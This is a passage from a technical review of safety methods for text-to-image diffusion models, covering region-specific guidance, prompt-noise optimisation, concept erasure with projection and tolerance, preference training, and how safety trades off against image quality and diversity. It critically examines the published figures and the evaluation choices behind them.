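CASG hardly changed the side effects of Safe Latent Diffusion. On harmless captions, the CLIP score was 29.2 without CASG and 29.4 with it, compared with 31.4 for the unprotected model. CASG always picks a harm category, even for harmless prompts, so it targets harm more precisely but still applies safety guidance to those prompts. Adding CASG to SAFREE improved safety less than adding it to Safe Latent Diffusion, and raised FID from 43.8 to 46.3.

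### Changing only part of the picture

If a picture contains one unsafe object, the rest of it needs no change. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SafeCtrl*, add a small trained module to Stable Diffusion 2.1 that produces a risk map, with a value for each position in the latent. A second module computes a safe version of the cross-attention output, and the program blends the two:

new output = (1 − risk) × original output + risk × safe output

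That layer's output stays unchanged where the risk is 0, and nine tenths of it comes from the safe version where the risk is 0.9. The researchers trained the second module on pairs of safe and unsafe pictures, so training it required no hand-drawn outlines of unsafe regions.

NudeNet detected nudity 586 times in the unprotected model's I2P pictures and 55 times with SafeCtrl. Applying the same suppression to the whole picture lowered the count slightly, to 48, but raised FID on those prompts from 12.1 to 20.7 and reduced the CLIP score from 31.5 to 30.5. Restricting the change to a region therefore preserved much more of the picture, with seven more detections.

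The risk map is least accurate early in generation, when there is little to recognise. Its accuracy rose sharply only in roughly the last fifth of the noise schedule, so SafeCtrl acts mainly in the later steps, after the composition has formed. The accuracy scores also come from cars, faces and horses, because no large collection of unsafe pictures has outlines to test against, so they are weak evidence of how well the module finds a wound or a partly hidden weapon. The blending guarantees that safe areas stay unchanged only within one layer, although Zhang, Xie and colleagues write that these areas stay entirely untouched. Later layers exchange information between positions, so a change in one region can still affect another.

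### Repairing a picture after it fails a check

A finished picture is easier to judge than a noisy latent. Two methods generate a picture first and intervene only if a classifier marks it as unsafe. Both are meant to give the user a safe picture instead of a refusal.

Peng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization*, adjust the prompt embedding and the random noise together. After each attempt, the program calculates how small changes to both would affect the classifier's score, makes those changes and generates the picture again. It minimises:

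total loss = toxicity + λ × noise penalty

Toxicity is 5 × (1 − the probability that Q16 assigns to "safe"), so it ranges from 0 to 5. The penalty keeps the adjusted noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise, which the model needs to produce a normal picture, but it doesn't measure whether the picture still matches the prompt. Faithfulness to the prompt depends on stopping as soon as the picture passes the safety check, and on the step size, which sets how large each adjustment is.

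The researchers tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 331 of the hardest I2P prompts. For the other methods in the table, they generated ten pictures per prompt and kept the safest.

| Method | Unsafe, Q16 (%) | Unsafe, vision-language judges (%) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 31 | 27.3 |
| Negative prompt | 17 | 9 | 25.6 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 9 | 7 | 23.5 |
| Prompt-Noise Optimization, step size 0.01 | 12 | 8 | 25.8 |
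| The same, 0.02 | 6 | 7 | 24.5 |
| The same, 0.07 | 1 | 5 | 23.9 |

The method is optimised against Q16 and then tested with it first, so the 1% is not independent evidence. The method still does better when vision-language models judge the pictures, but only by a point or two, and one point is about three pictures. The case for adjusting both the embedding and the noise is stronger. Changing only the embedding left 3% of pictures unsafe by Q16 but lowered the CLIP score to 20.8, while changing only the noise kept the score at 26.7 but left 20% unsafe. Peng and colleagues explain that the embedding mostly determines what the picture shows, and the noise how the model renders it.

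*DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) only needs to submit prompts and receive pictures, whereas Prompt-Noise Optimization needs access to the model's internals. When NudeNet flags a picture, a language model proposes words to add to the end of the prompt. The image generator makes a quick picture for each proposal, and CLIP compares it with pictures from a pool of 25 safe and 25 unsafe examples made by the same generator. The search keeps the four best candidates and repeats until it has added 12 tokens.

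The paper defines the task as lowering the unsafe rate while keeping the new prompt's meaning above a faithfulness threshold. But the search score measures only similarity to safe and unsafe pictures, so nothing enforces the threshold. The original words stay in the prompt, which helps preserve some of its meaning, but the researchers report that the added words sometimes introduce popular subjects such as Minions. They leave adding a constraint on meaning to future work.

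Averaged over four sets of attack prompts, DiSCO lowered the unsafe rate from 19% to 10% on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 41% to 22% on a FLUX model. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the erasure method RECE, the rate fell from 13% to 4%. The unsafe rate can't rise in these tests, because they count any picture that passed the first check as safe both before and after. Chance also accounts for much of the drop. On 340 prompts that had all produced flagged pictures, adding random words lowered the unsafe rate from 100% to 73%, and the full search lowered it to 63%. Redrawing each original prompt with a new seed would show how much of the drop to 73% happens without added words.

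### Detector errors, computing time and extra settings

A method that acts only on flagged pictures can't repair the unsafe ones its detector misses. Suppose 50 of 100 pictures are unsafe, the detector catches 40, and the method repairs half of those. If the same detector scores the result, the unsafe rate appears to fall from 40% to 20%, but 30 pictures are still unsafe. The DiSCO tests use NudeNet both to flag pictures and to score the results, so they need a hand-labelled sample or a second classifier.

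When Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues applied DiSCO to every prompt in a set of harmless captions, the CLIP score fell by about 5%, which is an estimate of the damage per false alarm. The average drop across users would be much smaller, in proportion to how often the detector flags harmless prompts.

The extra computing time also varies widely. These are the published times per image on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Only rows from the same study are comparable.

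| Method | Study | Seconds without it | Seconds with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Removal Guidance, nudity | Choi and colleagues | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| The same, nudity and violence | Choi and colleagues | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| SAFREE | Choi and colleagues | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| SAFREE | Chang and colleagues | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Static negative prompt | Chang and colleagues | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Dynamic negative prompt | Chang and colleagues | 8.0 | 29.7 |

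CASG makes nine noise predictions per step, including one for each of its seven categories, while Safe Latent Diffusion makes three. Prompt-Noise Optimization took under 20 seconds for more than 60% of the I2P prompts, but the smallest step size needed about 21 rounds on average, compared with about 7 for the largest. DiSCO generates 180 images at four steps each, and these 720 steps take about as much computation as 14 ordinary 50-step images. If it ran on 1% of requests, it would add about 14% to the total computation.

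An operator must also tune each detector's settings for each model. In Concept Removal Guidance, k is 16 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL but 1,024 for Stable Diffusion 3, and the best thresholds were 30, 75 and 0 respectively. The operator must also choose the wording of the negative prompt. Choi and colleagues chose theirs by measuring which words matched pictures from two of the three attack sets they later used for testing, which may have inflated the results. With eight words suggested by the chatbot Grok instead, the average unsafe rate rose from 8% to 12%.

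None of the main results for these methods includes a separate measure of diversity, and FID can't replace one because it doesn't distinguish lost variety from other changes. This omission matters most for the prompts that trigger a method. DiSCO, for instance, steers images towards a small pool of safe examples, which could make the images it alters resemble one another even if the rest stay varied. An average over all prompts would hide this, but researchers could test for it by calculating the Vendi score separately for prompts that did and didn't trigger the method.

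## Balancing safety and preservation during training

A developer who trains safety into a model has to choose the balance between safety and side effects before training. Most developers use a loss with two terms. The safety term penalises harmful responses to unsafe prompts, and the preservation term penalises changes to the model's responses to harmless prompts. A weight sets how much each term counts.

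### A safety term and a preservation term

Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, apply such a loss to the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove nudity:

total loss = preservation − λ × displacement

Preservation is the average distance between the old and new embeddings of 30,000 harmless prompts. Displacement measures how far the embeddings of 30,000 unsafe prompts have moved. Minimising the total keeps the harmless embeddings near their old positions and pushes the unsafe ones away from theirs, with λ setting the strength of the push.

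Hu and colleagues measure displacement as minus the absolute cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings. This starts at −1 and reaches its maximum of 0 when the two are at right angles. With their λ of 0.2, moving an unsafe prompt can therefore lower the loss by at most 0.2. Ordinary distance has no maximum, so training could keep lowering the loss by pushing unsafe prompts farther away. In their tests, ordinary distance also removed less nudity and needed a different range of λ, so the same λ can have quite different effects in two losses.

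SafeText measured preservation by comparing pictures generated from the same harmless prompt and seed before and after training. It used LPIPS, a distance based on a neural network's features that is 0 for identical pictures. Its method scored about 0.21, compared with 0.50 to 0.51 for ESD and 0.51 to 0.67 for AdvUnlearn. On average, the method also removed at least 98% of the exposed body parts that NudeNet counted in the original model's pictures.

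As λ rose, LPIPS rose too, while the removal rate climbed and then levelled off. Beyond that point, a larger λ damages harmless pictures and adds little safety. More training epochs and a higher learning rate had much the same effects, so readers can infer little about the balance from a published λ without those settings.

### A sweep of nine weights

Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PromptSafe*, leave the model's weights unchanged. They train a "soft prompt", an extra embedding that the program puts in front of the user's prompt. Their data are 572 unsafe prompts, each paired with a safe rewrite by GPT-4o. The loss is:

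total loss = λ × safety + (1 − λ) × preservation

The safety term trains the soft prompt to bring the noise prediction for an unsafe prompt closer, by a set margin, to the prediction for its safe rewrite than to the prediction made without the soft prompt. The preservation term penalises any change the soft prompt makes to the prediction for the safe rewrite. These rewrites are a narrow sample of harmless prompts, because each began as an unsafe prompt.

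The table shows their results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for sexual prompts, after 500 training steps. Without the soft prompt, 72.6% of pictures were unsafe and the CLIP score on harmless captions was 26.56.

| λ | Unsafe (%) | CLIP score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66.5 | 26.33 | 0.699 |
| 0.2 | 15.0 | 25.96 | 0.703 |
| 0.3 | 12.5 | 25.20 | 0.713 |
| 0.4 | 8.0 | 24.54 | 0.718 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 24.45 | 0.710 |
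| 0.6 | 7.0 | 24.37 | 0.715 |
| 0.7 | 6.0 | 24.23 | 0.721 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 20.34 | 0.714 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 21.17 | 0.731 |

Most of the safety gain comes with only a small drop in CLIP score. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the unsafe rate by 51.5 points and the CLIP score by only 0.37, whereas raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 lowers the unsafe rate by 5 points but the CLIP score by 3.89.

Jing and colleagues recommend a λ between 0.6 and 0.7 as the best trade-off. The table gives a good reason to keep λ below 0.8, but it doesn't show that their range is better than lower values. A developer who could accept 8% unsafe images would get a higher CLIP score at 0.4, and one who could accept 15% would get an even higher score at 0.2.

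The curve also isn't smooth, since a λ of 0.4 beats 0.5 on both the unsafe rate and the CLIP score. All the unsafe rates are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests about 200 test images, so the gap between 8% and 10% may be only four images. Repeating training with other random seeds would show which of these small differences are real.

The LPIPS values here are not comparable with SafeText's. The unprotected model scores 0.695, so the reference images can't be its own outputs and are presumably the photographs paired with the captions. Two different pictures of the same scene already have a high LPIPS distance, so damage to the generated images can raise the score only a little.

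### What a gate adds

PromptSafe uses a small classifier, called a gate, to give each prompt a toxicity score between 0 and 1. PromptSafe then multiplies the soft prompt by this score so that harmless prompts receive very little of it. The score averaged 0.99 for malicious prompts and 0.07 for harmless ones.

The CLIP score was 26.34 with the gate, close to the unprotected model's, but fell to 22.55 without it. The unsafe rate was also higher without the gate, which is odd because the gate can only weaken the soft prompt.

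Jing and colleagues probably ran their sweep without the gate, because the sweep gives a CLIP score of 24.23 at a λ of 0.7 and 500 steps, while another test with the same settings and the gate gives 26.10. If so, the recommended range may be too cautious for the full system, since a developer can use a stronger soft prompt when a gate protects most harmless prompts.

The drawback is that the method depends on its classifier, which misjudged 7% of harmless prompts. When Jing and colleagues attacked the classifier directly by altering its input embedding, its accuracy on malicious prompts fell from 99% to 70%. As a result, the unsafe rate rose from 6.25% to 11%, and faithfulness to the prompt, measured by CLIP score, fell from 26.10 to 24.59.

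### A loss with five weights

Some losses have more than two terms, as in *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026), a successor to Safe-CLIP that retrains both CLIP's text encoder and its image encoder. Safe-CLIP's training treated every generated caption and picture as unsafe. In the new dataset, ViSUv2, only 52.3% of the generated pairs have both an unsafe caption and an unsafe picture. For example, a caption about fraud may produce a picture of an ordinary office.

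ShieldCLIP therefore labels text and picture separately and gives each case its own loss term. Two terms preserve real pairs and harmless generated items. A third, called redirection, pulls unsafe items towards their safe counterparts. The last two handle pairs with one unsafe side and keep text and picture matched when both sides are unsafe. The table lists the five weights in that order.

The unsafe rate is for images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the search columns show the share of unsafe queries whose top result was harmful. These measures all use ViSUv2, while FID and CLIP similarity use 30,000 COCO samples.

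| Setting | Weights | Unsafe pictures (%) | FID | CLIP similarity | Image-to-text search (%) | Text-to-image search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 25.4 | 14.7 | 0.266 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| High preservation | 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | 3.3 | 15.1 | 0.258 | 34.5 | 18.9 |
| Medium preservation | 0.25, 0.25, 0.1, 0.1, 0.25 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 0.255 | 33.9 | 11.4 |
| Selected | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.0 | 17.8 | 0.255 | 20.8 | 3.5 |
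| Medium redirection | 0.1, 0.1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.1 | 0.8 | 18.1 | 0.244 | 10.9 | 2.1 |
| High redirection | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.7 | 19.6 | 0.241 | 8.2 | 1.5 |
| Cosine losses only | – | 2.8 | 80.3 | 0.096 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

For image generation, most of the reduction in unsafe images occurs even when the weights favour preservation. The high-preservation setting cuts unsafe images from 25.4% to 3.3% and raises FID by only 0.4. The selected setting cuts them by another 2.3 percentage points and raises FID by another 2.7.

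The best weights depend on what the encoder is used for. Going from the selected setting to high redirection only reduces unsafe generated images from 1.0% to 0.7%, but it cuts harmful image-to-text results from 20.8% to 8.2%. A company that only generates images would get worse FID and CLIP similarity in exchange for an image-to-text improvement it doesn't use. Several weights change between most rows, so a developer can't tell from the sweep which one to adjust.

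The last row changes the loss itself instead of its weights. It drops the contrastive terms, which pull matching texts and pictures together and push mismatched ones apart, and keeps only terms that pull embeddings towards targets. Text-to-image search then returned no harmful results, but image-to-text search returned only harmful ones, so testing only text-to-image search would have missed the failure. Poppi and colleagues attribute the failure to the shared space losing its structure, and the FID of 80.3 supports this explanation.

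The evidence that separate labels protect harmless content is weaker. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Safe-CLIP had a better FID (15.7) and CLIP similarity (0.259) than the selected ShieldCLIP setting, though 6.1% of its images were unsafe. ShieldCLIP's high-preservation setting provides stronger evidence because it produced fewer unsafe images than Safe-CLIP, with a better FID and almost the same CLIP similarity.

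Part of that gain comes from the new dataset. Retraining Safe-CLIP on ViSUv2 lowered its unsafe rate on that dataset to 1.3%, close to ShieldCLIP's 1.0%. On I2P, the retrained Safe-CLIP had an unsafe rate of 8.1%, compared with 3.5% for ShieldCLIP, so the separate labels seem to improve safety on prompts from another source.

### When the two updates conflict

At each training step, a program calculates the small change to the model's weights that would lower a loss fastest. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the best change is (1, 0) for erasure and (−0.6, 0.8) for preservation.

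Multiplying the two changes entry by entry and adding the results gives their dot product, which is −0.6. The negative sign means that they conflict, so a small step along (1, 0) makes preservation worse. Projection removes the conflicting part by adding 0.6 times the preservation change:

(1, 0) + 0.6 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, 0.48)

The dot product of this new update with the preservation change is zero, so to first order (for a small enough step) it no longer harms preservation. The table compares the options, measuring progress by each update's dot product with each ideal change.

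| Update | Change to the two weights | Progress on erasure | Progress on preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure only | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.6 |
| Half the projection | (0.82, 0.24) | 0.82 | −0.3 |
| Full projection | (0.64, 0.48) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Equal-weight average | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The equal-weight average helps both erasure and preservation, so a fixed weight doesn't necessarily harm one of them when they conflict. The projected update points in the same direction as (0.4, 0.3), the weighted average with 0.625 on erasure and 0.375 on preservation.

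Unlike a fixed weighting, projection changes the weight on preservation from step to step. If the dot product at a later step were −0.2, a weight of about 0.17 would be enough to prevent harm to preservation. A fixed weight of 0.375 would then slow erasure more than necessary, and it would protect too little at steps where the conflict was strong enough to need a higher weight.

### Projection in AEGIS

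Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, use projection to make concept erasure resist attack prompts. Their update is:

update = erasure change + multiplier × preservation change

When the two changes conflict, their dot product is negative, and the multiplier is ω times its absolute value, divided by the squared length of the preservation change. In the example, an ω of 1 gives the full projection and 0.5 gives half of it. Without a conflict, the multiplier is 0 and the model trains on erasure alone. ω starts at 0 and rises during training.

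The preservation loss is half the squared distance between the current weights and the original ones. It needs no harmless prompts, so nobody has to guess which concepts to protect, but it doesn't evaluate any images either. It penalizes all weight changes of the same size equally, though some weights surely matter more than others.

This choice also makes conflict almost inevitable. After one erasure step, the preservation change points back to the starting weights, so another step in the same direction conflicts with it. Full projection would block that second step, which helps explain why Li and colleagues keep ω small at first. They found a conflict in many training steps, but with this loss that shows only that the weights kept moving away from the start, not whether harmless pictures got worse.

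### Erasure under a tolerance

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, state the problem as a limit rather than a weight. At each step, the method looks for the update that makes the most progress on erasure while harming preservation by no more than a tolerance ε. A penalty on the update's length keeps it from growing without bound. The solution again adds a multiple of the preservation change:

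multiplier = (conflict − ε) / squared length of the preservation change

Here "conflict" is the size of the negative dot product, which is 0.6 in the example. A tolerance of 0 gives a multiplier of 0.6 and the full projection. A tolerance of 0.3 gives the half projection, and a tolerance of 0.6 or more leaves the erasure update unchanged.

The tolerance prevents training from getting stuck. If the best change for erasure were (1, 0) and the best change for preservation were (−1, 0), full projection would leave (0, 0) and the model would never learn. A tolerance of 0.3 leaves (0.3, 0), so erasure continues slowly.

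However, the limit applies to each step, so the permitted harm can add up. With a step size of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.3, a thousand steps could raise the preservation loss by about 0.3. A developer who wants to cap the total harm must therefore limit the number of steps as well. They must also check the finished model, because the calculation ignores the curvature of the loss.

Calculating both changes at every step roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Fan and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the multiplier gradually. They raise it when an update harms preservation by more than the tolerance and lower it when the harm is below the tolerance. *Z-Erase*, the method for Z-Image described earlier, also formulates erasure with a preservation tolerance and a multiplier.

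### Does projection beat a fixed weight?

Li and colleagues removed one part of AEGIS at a time and tested each version on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured attack success, the share of optimised attack prompts that still produced nudity.

| Version | Attack success (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 100 | 16.70 | 0.311 |
| No projection | 26.2 | 19.84 | 0.284 |
| Full projection throughout (ω = 1) | 14.1 | 17.31 | 0.308 |
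| Rising ω (AEGIS) | 8.5 | 17.43 | 0.305 |
| Harmless training images instead of weight distance | 9.9 | 18.15 | 0.295 |
| No learned target | 52.1 | 17.54 | 0.305 |

Both versions with projection beat the version without it on all three measures. This is encouraging, but there was only one unprojected version, and a badly chosen weight could explain its worse results. A fair test would train models with a range of fixed weights, as PromptSafe and ShieldCLIP do, and check whether the projected model lies beyond the whole curve those models form.

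A rising ω lowered attack success by 5.6 points, but full projection throughout had the better FID and CLIP score. The results therefore show a trade-off between robustness and preservation that depends on ω, not the claimed improvement in both over a fixed ω. The convergence proof offers little support for that claim because it assumes a convex erasure loss, which neural networks generally don't have.

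In the main comparison for nudity, AEGIS outperformed five of ten earlier methods, including ESD and RECE, under all three attacks and on both FID and CLIP score. The other five were far easier to attack but had a better FID, a better CLIP score or both. However, Li and colleagues applied every method to the denoising network, whereas AdvUnlearn normally edits the text encoder. The 65% attack success rate against AdvUnlearn therefore does not apply to its usual version, which resisted attacks well in tests by Yousaf and colleagues.

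AEGIS was also weaker on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the same type of attack succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 58.5% against the next best method.

Fan and colleagues report better erasure and fidelity than earlier methods on newer models, FLUX for images and Open-Sora for video. Besides projection, their method adds a term for the attention maps and another that separates the erased concept from unrelated ones. Any of these parts could explain the improvement, so the results don't show whether projection works better than a well-chosen fixed weight.

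### What replaces the removed concept

The safety term also needs a target, which is what the model should predict instead of the unwanted concept. Many methods use an empty prompt or a generic phrase such as "a photo". PromptSafe and ShieldCLIP use a safe version of the same scene, which encourages the model to keep the harmless parts. SafeText sets no target and only moves the embeddings of unsafe prompts away from their original positions.

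*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models and Where to Find Them* (Bui and colleagues, 2025) argues that using one generic target ignores how erasing a concept affects other concepts. Its method, AGE, chooses a target for each concept it removes. The table gives Li and colleagues' results for three methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 under the same type of attack as above.

| Concept removed | Method | Attack success (%) | FID | CLIP score |
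|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | ESD | 73.2 | 18.18 | 0.302 |
| | AGE | 90.1 | 16.79 | 0.309 |
| | AEGIS | 8.5 | 17.43 | 0.303 |
| Van Gogh's style | ESD | 36 | 18.71 | 0.290 |
| | AGE | 72 | 17.32 | 0.310 |
| | AEGIS | 12 | 17.25 | 0.310 |
| Churches | ESD | 60 | 20.95 | 0.300 |
| | AGE | 62 | 17.49 | 0.304 |
| | AEGIS | 6 | 19.06 | 0.305 |

AGE caused fewer side effects than ESD for all three concepts, but it was easier to attack each time. For nudity, its FID was within 0.1 of the unprotected model's, and nine in ten attacks succeeded. A target may cause fewer side effects because it removes less of the concept. But the methods differ in more than their targets, so we can't tell from the table whether the targets explain these results.

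AEGIS learns which embedding to erase. Li and colleagues first used ESD to erase "nudity" and measured how much the model's predictions for related words changed. The predictions for "naked" changed considerably, but those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" hardly changed. They concluded that a single word lies too far from the centre of the concept for erasing it to erase the related words too. AEGIS therefore searches for an embedding near that centre and trains the model to steer away from it.

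Adding AEGIS's learned target to ESD cut attack success from 76% to 26%, and adding it to AdvUnlearn cut it from 65% to 6%. In the earlier test of AEGIS's parts, removing the target raised attack success from 8.5% to 52.1% and barely changed FID and CLIP score. The target improved robustness more than projection did, so a developer with time to add only one might start with the target.

### Preference and reward training

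Preference training replaces the separate safety and preservation terms with pairs of pictures for the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For diffusion models, it compares how well the network predicts the noise in each picture before and after training:

margin = (old error − new error, safe picture) − (old error − new error, unsafe picture)

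The loss falls as this margin grows. Suppose both old errors are 1. If the new errors are 0.9 on the safe picture and 1.3 on the unsafe one, the margin is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. If they are 1.1 and 1.5, the margin is −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4, so the loss is the same even though the second model has become worse at the safe picture.

A setting called β multiplies the margin inside the loss. With a larger β, the loss flattens out at a smaller margin, so training pushes the model less strongly away from the original. β therefore acts much like a preservation weight, but only for the kinds of prompt in the training pairs.

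Poppi and colleagues compared ShieldCLIP with SafetyDPO, a 2025 method that trains on preference data. The unsafe rates are for I2P.

| Image model | Method | Unsafe (%) | FID | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | 38.1 | 14.7 | 0.266 |
| | SafetyDPO | 11.4 | 20.9 | 0.254 |
| | ShieldCLIP | 3.5 | 17.8 | 0.255 |
| SDXL | None | 33.6 | 13.0 | 0.269 |
| | SafetyDPO | 8.7 | 22.3 | 0.259 |
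| | ShieldCLIP | 4.6 | 17.4 | 0.258 |

SafetyDPO made Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL much safer, but raised their FID by 42% and 72%, respectively. Its CLIP similarity was almost the same as ShieldCLIP's, so the extra damage seems to be more to how the pictures look than to what they show. The weakness in the margin or a distinctive style in the training pictures could explain this. The comparison comes from ShieldCLIP's developers and uses one setting of each method, so it doesn't show that preference training is worse in general.

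In reward training, the model generates pictures instead of learning from fixed pairs, a scoring program rates them, and each update makes highly rated pictures more likely. A reward for safety alone would ignore the other aims, so developers have to add rewards for faithfulness and quality, or a penalty for deviating from the original model. The relative sizes of these terms act as loss weights.

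### Does diversity survive training?

SafeText, PromptSafe, ShieldCLIP and AEGIS have no loss term that rewards variety, and their published tests don't measure how much generated pictures vary. Poppi and colleagues report Vendi scores, but for the captions and pictures in their dataset, not for the output of the retrained models.

SafeText provides the best indirect evidence about whether variety survives. It uses LPIPS to compare the pictures that the original and modified models generate from the same harmless prompt and seed. If every pair is nearly identical, the variety must survive too. SafeText also calculates FID against the original model's pictures instead of photographs, so a loss of variety would normally make the score worse. However, its FID of 28 to 32 is inflated because each set has only 1,000 pictures, so it can't show how much variety was lost.

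The evaluations of PromptSafe, ShieldCLIP and AEGIS provide less evidence about diversity. PromptSafe uses LPIPS to compare images with an outside reference, and the other two rely on FID and CLIP score. None of these measurements reliably shows whether images for the same prompt have become more alike. Staying close to the original weights, as AEGIS does, makes a large loss of diversity less likely but doesn't rule it out.

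Prompts near the removed concept are most at risk of losing diversity, because training steers many different unsafe requests towards safe targets. Safe rewrites like PromptSafe's would make good test prompts. A developer could generate ten images for each rewrite before and after training and compare the Vendi scores for each prompt. Repeating this for several values of λ would add the diversity scores missing from the sweeps above.

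## Comparing settings, choosing one and reporting the result

When a developer tests a range of safety weights, usually no setting is best on every measure, so the developer needs a way to discard poor settings and then choose among the rest. Vice and colleagues' comparison of six settings on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a good example because they published figures for quality, safety and diversity together.

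### Finding the dominated settings

The table includes FID and the change in compactness, both introduced earlier, for which lower is better. It adds the SaDi index, which combines the unsafe rate with semantic disruption and for which higher is better. The last three columns show whether a setting is on the Pareto front, meaning that no other row dominates it on the measures counted.

| Setting | FID | SaDi index | Change in compactness | On the front, all three measures | On the front without compactness | On the front without FID |
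|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 46.5 | 75.6 | 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safe weight 0.75 | 45.0 | 82.3 | 55 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safe weight 0.85 | 43.4 | 84.1 | 248 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safe weight 0.95 | 57.1 | 93.6 | 1,556 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest | 38.3 | 90.7 | 15,330 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safe-CLIP | 45.2 | 75.0 | 16,075 | No | No | No |

When all three measures are considered, only Safe-CLIP is dominated. The 0.75 setting, the 0.85 setting and the strongest preset of Safe Latent Diffusion each beat it on every measure. The unprotected model stays on the front simply because its change in compactness is zero by definition, and no other setting matches that. Developers can therefore use dominance to rule out bad settings, but not to decide whether to use a safety measure at all.

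Without the diversity measure, the strongest Safe Latent Diffusion preset dominates every setting except 0.95, so a developer who looked only at FID and the SaDi index would discard the two mild settings that preserved the most diversity. If FID is left out instead, the 0.95 setting dominates that preset because it has a higher SaDi index and a much smaller change in compactness. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, Safe-CLIP is again the only dominated setting when all three measures are used, but four settings rather than two remain when diversity is left out.

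The case against Safe-CLIP is also weaker than it appears in the table. The SaDi index combines two losses, so one option can dominate another on the index without dominating it on each loss separately. Safe-CLIP left 32.6% of pictures unsafe and the 0.75 setting left 35.5%, so the 0.75 setting no longer dominates Safe-CLIP when the unsafe rate is compared separately. The 0.85 setting still does, but its unsafe rate of 31.9% is less than one percentage point lower than Safe-CLIP's. Its dominance also depends on the zero disruption that Vice and colleagues assigned to their own method without measuring it.

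FID causes a different problem. A dominance analysis assumes that each measure has a better and a worse direction, but on I2P prompts a lower FID can come from lost variety or lost artistic style, as explained earlier. If that is why the strongest Safe Latent Diffusion preset has the lowest FID, the preset is on the front because of a defect.

### What the SaDi index rewards

Vice and colleagues define the index as:

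SaDi = 1 − (0.5 × S + 0.5 × disruption)

Disruption is the mean shift of harmless phrases towards the no-prompt result. The paper describes S as "mean generated image safety", but the published values fit only if S is the unsafe rate. For Safe-CLIP, an unsafe rate of 32.6% and a disruption of 17.5% give 1 − (0.326 + 0.175)/2 = 0.7495, which matches the published score of 75.0. Using the safe rate of 67.4% instead would give 57.6, and safer models would get lower scores.

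Equal weighting is a choice, so the last three columns give the index for three different weights on the unsafe rate, with the remaining weight on disruption.

| Setting, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Unsafe (%) | Disruption | Index at 0.2 | Index at 0.5 | Index at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 48.9 | 0 | 90.2 | 75.6 | 60.9 |
| Safe-CLIP | 32.6 | 17.5 | 79.5 | 75.0 | 70.4 |
| UCE | 31.3 | 13.5 | 82.9 | 77.6 | 72.3 |
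| Receler | 27.0 | 13.8 | 83.6 | 79.6 | 75.6 |
| Safe weight 0.75 | 35.5 | 0 | 92.9 | 82.3 | 71.6 |
| Safe weight 0.95 | 12.8 | 0 | 97.4 | 93.6 | 89.8 |

At equal weights, the unprotected model scores slightly better than Safe-CLIP, even though nearly half its pictures are unsafe. The order reverses once the weight on the unsafe rate passes about 0.52, and Receler scores better than the 0.75 setting once it passes about 0.62. Using the index to argue that editing a model does more harm than good therefore depends heavily on weighting the unsafe rate at 0.5.

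The 0.95 setting scores highest at every weighting because it has the lowest unsafe rate and an assigned disruption of zero. The rule assigns zero disruption to methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, so it would also give the lake-photograph program from earlier a score of 100. The strong preset of Safe Latent Diffusion scores 93.3, slightly below the 0.95 setting's 93.6. If measured disruption were 0.7 points higher for the 0.95 setting than for the strong preset, that lead would disappear.

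The index doesn't include fidelity, diversity or over-refusal, so the strongest Safe Latent Diffusion preset scores well above the 0.75 setting even though it changes compactness about 280 times as much.

That strongest preset's score is also puzzling because it implies a higher unsafe rate than weaker presets have. With no disruption assigned, its index of 90.7 implies an unsafe rate of 18.6%, whereas the main comparison gives 13.5% for the "strong" preset, one step weaker, and 17.7% for "medium". On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the strongest preset's index of 84.0 implies 32.0%, worse than the 25.3% for "weak". Schramowski and colleagues found the expected order in their own tests, with unsafe rates of 9% for the strongest preset and 13% for "strong".

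The most likely explanation is that the figures for the three weaker presets are among those that Vice and colleagues took from other papers. The strongest preset appears only in their supplement, which describes scores for pictures they generated themselves. The two sets of figures may therefore use different definitions of nudity. In the main comparison, the weak preset reduces the share of unsafe pictures from 64.8% to 13.9% for sexual prompts, but only from 38.6% to 30.6% for hateful prompts. This difference looks more like the result of a change in definition than an effect of the preset.

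Nobody can confirm this without category results for the strongest preset. If it is right, a like-for-like test of the strong preset would probably give an unsafe rate above 13.5%, and Vice and colleagues' method would have a larger lead than they claim.

### Comparing whole sweeps with hypervolume

Dominance compares individual settings. To compare two methods, each with its own sweep of settings, researchers often use the hypervolume, where larger is better. With two losses, the hypervolume is the area that a method's settings dominate, up to a reference point that marks the worst values worth counting.

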